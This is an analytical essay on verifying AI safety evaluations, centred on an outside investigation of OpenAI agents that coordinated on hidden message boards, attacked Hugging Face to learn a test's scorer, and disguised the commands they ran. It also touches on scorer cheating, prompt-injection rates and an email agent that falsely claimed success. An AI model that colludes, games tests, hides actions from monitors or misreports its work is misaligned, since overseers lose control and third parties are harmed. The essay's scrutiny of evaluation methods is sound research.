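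| Apollo at OpenAI | Only what OpenAI doesn't redact | Not on internal checkpoints | Only on released models |

The evaluations with the deepest access are among the hardest to check, which is partly unavoidable because they depend on evidence that companies would never make public. Outsiders can examine *Agents of Chaos* much more closely, but it may answer a less important question, since it contains no evidence about how a leading developer trains or monitors its agents.

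### What redaction statements add

Readers can learn from a redaction statement whether the missing material mattered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes one example, METR's report on how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But it disclosed that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted, and thezvi reports that these included the analysis of bottlenecks.

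The statement makes clear that readers have to trust METR for part of the argument. Otherwise, they might have assumed that the public evidence was all METR had. They still can't tell from the statement whether the hidden analysis is any good.

The most useful statement would cover what kind of material is missing, who asked for its removal and why, whether the evaluators agreed, and whether the conclusion would look stronger or weaker with the material included. METR's Frontier Risk Report provided less than this, since it did not mention some removals.

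### A second evaluator

A second evaluator with the same access can check what the public can't. They can re-analyse the unredacted records, repeat some runs and write a few tests of their own, without having to read everything. Suppose the first team reports no failures in 1,000 transcripts, and the second reads 60 chosen at random and also finds none. The second team can then be 95 per cent confident that the first missed failures in no more than about 5 per cent of the transcripts. That could still be nearly 50 transcripts, so checking for a severe but rare failure would require a larger sample.

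The time needed to check a result can be a serious obstacle. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A second team using the same agents might repeat the agents' mistakes, and neither team could find records that the company had withheld from both.

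Sending an unredacted report to a board committee is a weaker remedy. The committee can check whether the public version is misleading, but it can't check whether the evaluators misread their transcripts unless it also gets the transcripts.

### Registered plans and sealed tests

Evaluators can register a plan before the test, stating the number of runs, what will count as a failure and which runs they will exclude. The international network also recommends approving the experiments and draft reports of results before the model arrives. In a two-week evaluation, this also means that planning doesn't use up any of the access period.

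Registering the scoring rule matters most when the choice of rule changes the result a lot, as it did with cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A registered plan doesn't prove that the evaluators followed it, and it suits exploratory attacks less well because testers need to react to what the agent does. Testers can still commit to a fixed number of hours and to logging every attempt.

Evaluators can also keep their plan confidential at first. They publish its hash, which would expose any later change to the text, and release the plan once it no longer needs to be secret. They could cheat by preparing several plans and later revealing the most convenient one, so they should post all their hashes in one public place, where extra plans would be visible.

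Sealed tests address leakage and over-tuning. The network's guidance suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on most of the questions and keep the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final measurement. A trusted body could hold a larger sealed set and run it on each new model, which would allow fair comparisons without publishing the questions.

Outsiders can't check whether a withheld question is ambiguous or impossible. METR found its faulty tasks by reviewing failed runs, which outsiders can't do when the test is withheld. Publishing questions after retiring them would at least show whether the test's developers tend to write good ones.

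### Minimum reporting lists

Reporting standards help readers notice what is missing. STREAM (ChemBio), for instance, is meant to help readers judge whether a developer has disclosed enough for them to assess how rigorous its tests were. Following the standard doesn't make a careless test rigorous or prove that the developer ran the test as described.

The international network's guidance is more useful for deciding what to keep. Under it, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, and the logs of any AI model that scored them. They should also record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings, and label each run as a debugging run, a development run or part of the final test. Without those labels, someone re-analysing the logs could easily count a failed trial of the software as a failure by the agent.

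Evaluators who follow the guidance keep the logs but don't have to publish them, so a later check is possible but not guaranteed. The guidance also doesn't formally cover tests of agents, although the network says that many of the practices apply to them.

Even a team with two weeks and a strict confidentiality agreement could usually publish a table with one row per run. Each row would give the date, a label for the scenario, the model version, the outcome, the reason for any exclusion and the hash of the transcript. The table would reveal no dangerous instructions or private messages, but readers could use it to recount the failures and see how the team grouped the runs. If a second evaluator later gained access to the transcripts, they could use the hashes to check whether anyone had altered them since publication.

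## How are these reports judged without peer review?

Most short evaluations are released without peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few specialists whether a manuscript is good enough to publish. Reviewers check whether the method suits the question, the statistics are right, and the evidence supports the conclusions. They catch many errors that are visible in the text. A reviewer of *Agents of Chaos* would probably have asked why the abstract mentions eleven cases and the conclusion ten, and how many attacks the team tried in total.

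Reviewers rarely re-run a study, though, and seldom see confidential data. They wouldn't have checked Ash's mailbox to see whether the secret email was still there. Peer review wouldn't solve the problem of withheld materials, but it might make evaluators state their conclusions more carefully.

Peer review at a journal often takes months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after sending OpenAI a preliminary version, and *Agents of Chaos* came out in the same month as its experiments, so neither could have gone through a journal first. Press accounts of *Agents of Chaos* don't mention any review, and it is unclear whether the paper has been reviewed since.

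### What takes the place of reviewers

Short evaluations appear in system cards, on evaluators' websites, on preprint servers and on discussion forums. The developer decides what goes into its system card. Evaluators usually edit their own websites, though sometimes a developer must approve what they publish. Preprint servers post papers before peer review, with only light screening, and almost anyone can post on a forum.

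Some companies ask outsiders to review their methods before a release. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss, OpenAI's models with publicly downloadable weights. In the model card, OpenAI listed which outside recommendations it had adopted and why. Readers of a journal article often learn less about what its reviewers recommended. But OpenAI chose the question METR reviewed, and METR had to remove a reference to a pre-release draft because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

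Other reviews come after publication. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that a training mistake had not made its models' written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. Redwood had a reason to be polite, because it also used the review to invite other AI companies to send it similar documents.

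Witkin is much less polite in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that METR's time-horizon study used contrived tasks and timed a small, biased sample of people, many of them the researchers' peers, and that its "sheen of rigor" helped it spread. He credits METR with disclosing the first problem but says it was less open about the second. A journal's reviewers could have raised both objections before publication, and an editor could have insisted on an answer, but nobody can make an evaluator respond to a critic's essay.

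Evaluators sometimes answer readers' questions about their reports. In a forum discussion of METR's GPT-5 report, Sato of METR listed the redactions, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and repeated that none of them had affected the conclusions. This is more detail than many redaction statements give, but readers still have to take METR's word for it.

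### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach attracted far more public comment than most evaluations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

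Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked with them as a contractor. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before as a guide for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

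The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be effective. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

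METR had estimated that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had also said that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation was clearly the narrower kind, and the word "brief" in its title is accurate.

OpenAI had planned for only two days. The investigators' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the records, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This was a substantial improvement, because a sample chosen for signs of an attack can't show what the other agents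 on the board were doing.

The extra days also corrected a basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Cotra told The New York Times that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If they had published after the planned two days, they would probably have got an important part of the story wrong.

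To check how complete the new records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the records covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. But in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the faked commands they found were small and obvious tests. The investigators missed some of these at first, and they might have missed more skilful ones altogether.

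They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They could read what it had done but couldn't test whether different instructions would have changed its behaviour.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent, did most of the reading. These agents missed a large amount of data in one early figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The New York Times that the main problem was "very credulous" AI analysis. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately, although they saw no sign of it. They also said they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

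### What OpenAI could remove

According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. This redaction fits the agreed scope, but anyone trying to explain the behaviour would want the missing information.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can at least tell which words came from an agent.

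OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. The redaction statement doesn't cover these changes. Such edits can make a report less alarming without removing any important fact, and only someone who had both versions could tell whether that happened here.

### The argument about independence

The investigators shared a summary on a forum, where one reader argued that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it, limit future access, stop providing free computing, or invite no investigators next time. The reader praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while setting such restrictive terms. The reader suggested modeling future investigations on the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has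 when it investigates plane crashes.

The investigators partly agree. They say in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They still stand by their conclusions and call OpenAI "very forthcoming" with answers and data. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

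Much of the disagreement is about what "independent" means, and it becomes easier to settle if one asks who made each decision.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which dates to examine | OpenAI |
| Which questions to answer | OpenAI and the investigators together |
| Which records to share | OpenAI, which added more on request |
| How to analyse them | The investigators, with OpenAI's model |
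| What to conclude | The investigators |
| Which non-public details to publish | OpenAI |

The investigators reached their own conclusions but didn't control the evidence or the final text, so "external" would have been a safer word for the title than "independent".

Another forum reader thought the investigators should have refused the job because agents were already using message boards when the period under investigation began, so the records might not show how the cooperation had started. A reply pointed out that root causes were outside the agreed scope. The investigators had also requested and received the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access, on 26 June. It showed that a message board existed by then. For the ten days that followed, the investigators relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

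Refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's own report, which contains almost no direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. A narrow outside report is better than none, provided that people who cite it mention how narrow it was.

Some forum readers asked questions as good as a reviewer's. One asked whether the emotional language in the quoted reasoning, such as "OH MY GOD!", was typical. An investigator replied that excitement seemed common, but that they had mostly looked at moments when agents made large advances and hadn't studied emotional language systematically. That limitation matters to anyone drawing conclusions from the quotations. Other readers asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model for the analysis, because the report doesn't make this clear.

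Some of the criticism came from a colleague of Greenblatt's. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. Shlegeris said the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI has dealt with it.

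Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said secrecy was no excuse for limited access, because outside experts can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have trade secrets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration "an important precedent" and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

### How the press reported it

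Press reports on the breach varied in how closely they kept to the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says early on that OpenAI had limited the period under investigation. It gives the dates as 7 to 13 July, as does Greenblatt (2026) in a summary with the same title as the report. The report itself says the agreed period began on 26 June but that nearly all the transcripts came from the last week.

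Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) goes further, saying that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their test environments. Incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI make the general worry reasonable, but an investigation of one company's agents over a few weeks can't show that the claim is true of every lab. Axios also writes that "thousands" of agents used the message board, but the investigators counted about 1,200.

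Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, writes that the idea of defending humanity from rogue AI with other AI had just been tested in the real world and "came up short". That is a lot to conclude from six days of transcript reading by one model, especially one that had taken part in the attack. The same evidence could support a more hopeful headline, since the investigators learned most of what they know with AI's help.

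thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was enthusiastic. He found OpenAI's account disappointing and thought METR's showed almost exactly what people worried about AI had long predicted. Agreement of this kind isn't a check on the report, because a reader who expected the findings has little reason to look for mistakes in them.

*Agents of Chaos* had a similar reception on a smaller scale. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East covered it under the headline *When AI Agents Go Rogue in Real World Tests*, which refers to AI agents in general, and the article's introduction attributes the study to researchers from MIT, Stanford and Harvard. The rest of the article is more careful. It describes a controlled research setup with deliberately broad permissions, and says that the researchers didn't aim to measure how often failures occur.

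The paper also reports at least ten significant security breaches, but that number is hard to match to its main cases, some of which are not agent failures.

The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* does the reverse. Its headline describes a single agent that broke its own email program and claimed to have solved the problem. The article also reports the failed attacks, which people rarely mention when they retell the study. It discusses weaknesses in AI agents generally only near the end, where it cites other evidence, including an audit in which 91 per cent of attempts to inject instructions into OpenClaw succeeded.

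Neither article mentions that OpenClaw's documentation warns against sharing an agent among several people, or that the researchers ignored this advice. The Decoder blames OpenClaw's default settings instead. This omission matters more than the wording of either headline to a company deciding whether to use OpenClaw.

### Conflicts of interest that evaluators disclose

METR is unusually open about its reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. In disclosures quoted by NPR, it says that its access to non-public models and free computing encourages "a cordial relationship". It accepts no other payment from AI companies or their employees. METR shares a research centre, Constellation, with some employees of AI companies, and some people who worked directly on the evaluation have close personal relationships with staff at such companies. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy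 under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more ordinary commercial conflict. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The two companies also have a business partnership to encourage other companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press release about the evaluation.

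Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave few competent evaluators. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. The shortage of experts is a good reason to tolerate some personal connections, but a weaker reason to let an evaluator promote the products of the company it assesses.

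A disclosed conflict of interest is most useful to readers who consider which way it might bias the findings. METR's dependence on access gives it a reason to be lenient, so an alarming finding from METR is more convincing than one from an organisation with nothing to lose, and a reassuring finding is less convincing. Some critics of the Hugging Face report suspected the opposite bias, arguing that people who already worry about AI taking control will look for evidence of it and find it. Both biases can exist at once, and readers can't assume they cancel out.

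Journalists have conflicts too. The New York Times disclosed in its article about the investigation that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

### Who reads these reports, and for what

Researchers mostly want to know whether the method can support the claim, so they look for the number of attempts, the comparison case and the logs. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as tests move from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents. This makes a count of failures from six agents sharing a chat server harder to interpret than a score on a fixed set of questions.

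Journalists work to deadlines and need events that readers can picture, so an agent destroying its own email program makes a better story than a statistical result such as a confidence interval. This is a reasonable way to choose a story, but it favours the most striking case over the most typical one.

A developer needs enough detail to reproduce and fix a failure, preferably before attackers read about it. A company considering buying the agent needs to know whether the tested tools, permissions and safeguards match the ones it plans to use.

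Regulators need to compare companies, which is difficult when each company decides what to report. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The New York Times that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't know, because companies don't have to report such incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told NPR that laws should require outside evaluations and set out how extensive they must be. A legal minimum wouldn't make every evaluation good, but it would give evaluators some protection when a company offers them only three days.

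Funders decide what happens after a pilot, so they look for evidence that a larger study is possible and worth its price. For them, one of the most useful facts in the Hugging Face report may be that six days of analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing. A study that found nothing could still persuade them to fund a larger one if it showed that the method works and how the time was spent.

### An invented report

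Suppose three auditors write a report, similar to many real ones, on two weeks of testing a company's email agent. In 40 sessions, they try to make the agent leak private data, and they see no leak. They test nothing else for comparison and release no logs, prompts or scoring rules. The company's press release then makes four claims.

The first claim, that the auditors saw no failure in these sessions, holds if their records are sound and they would have recognised a leak. The most useful addition would be a second evaluator with access to the logs. One person could check all forty sessions, unless they are as long as the Hugging Face transcripts.

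The second claim, that the agent fails in under 1 per cent of sessions, doesn't follow from 40 clean sessions. They give an upper bound of about 7 per cent, even if the sessions were independent. An agent that leaked in 2 per cent of sessions would have a 45 per cent chance of getting through all 40 without a leak. To support the claim, the auditors mainly need more sessions, 299 in total with no failure. At their pace of four per working day, that would take about 15 weeks, so they would have to automate most of the work or make a weaker claim.

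The company also says that the agent is safer than its previous version. The report has no baseline, so it provides no evidence for this. The best addition would be to test the previous version in the same 40 sessions, but even that might not be enough to support the claim. With no failures by the new version, the old one would have to fail at least six times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

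Finally, the press release calls the agent safe to deploy. Whether it is depends on what the agent will be allowed to do, how much harm a leak would cause, and how many leaks the company and its customers are willing to accept. More test sessions wouldn't answer these questions. The most useful addition is a written description of the intended use, with a maximum acceptable failure rate that the company sets before the test. If the agent will handle 1,000 similar sessions a day, for example, the 40 clean sessions can't rule out about 70 leaks a day, a limit few companies would accept if they had to write it down.

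The report is worth considering even though it is small. An agent that leaked in 10 per cent of such sessions would have had only a 1.5 per cent chance of completing all 40 without a leak, so the result is fairly good evidence against a leak rate that high under these attacks. A single well-documented leak would have shown that the agent can fail, but a sceptic who rejects every study with 40 sessions would have to reject that result too.

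The auditors' independence makes only the first of the four claims more believable, since they have less reason than the company to hide a leak. Even a reader who trusts the auditors completely should reject the 1 per cent claim, because 40 sessions are too few to support it.
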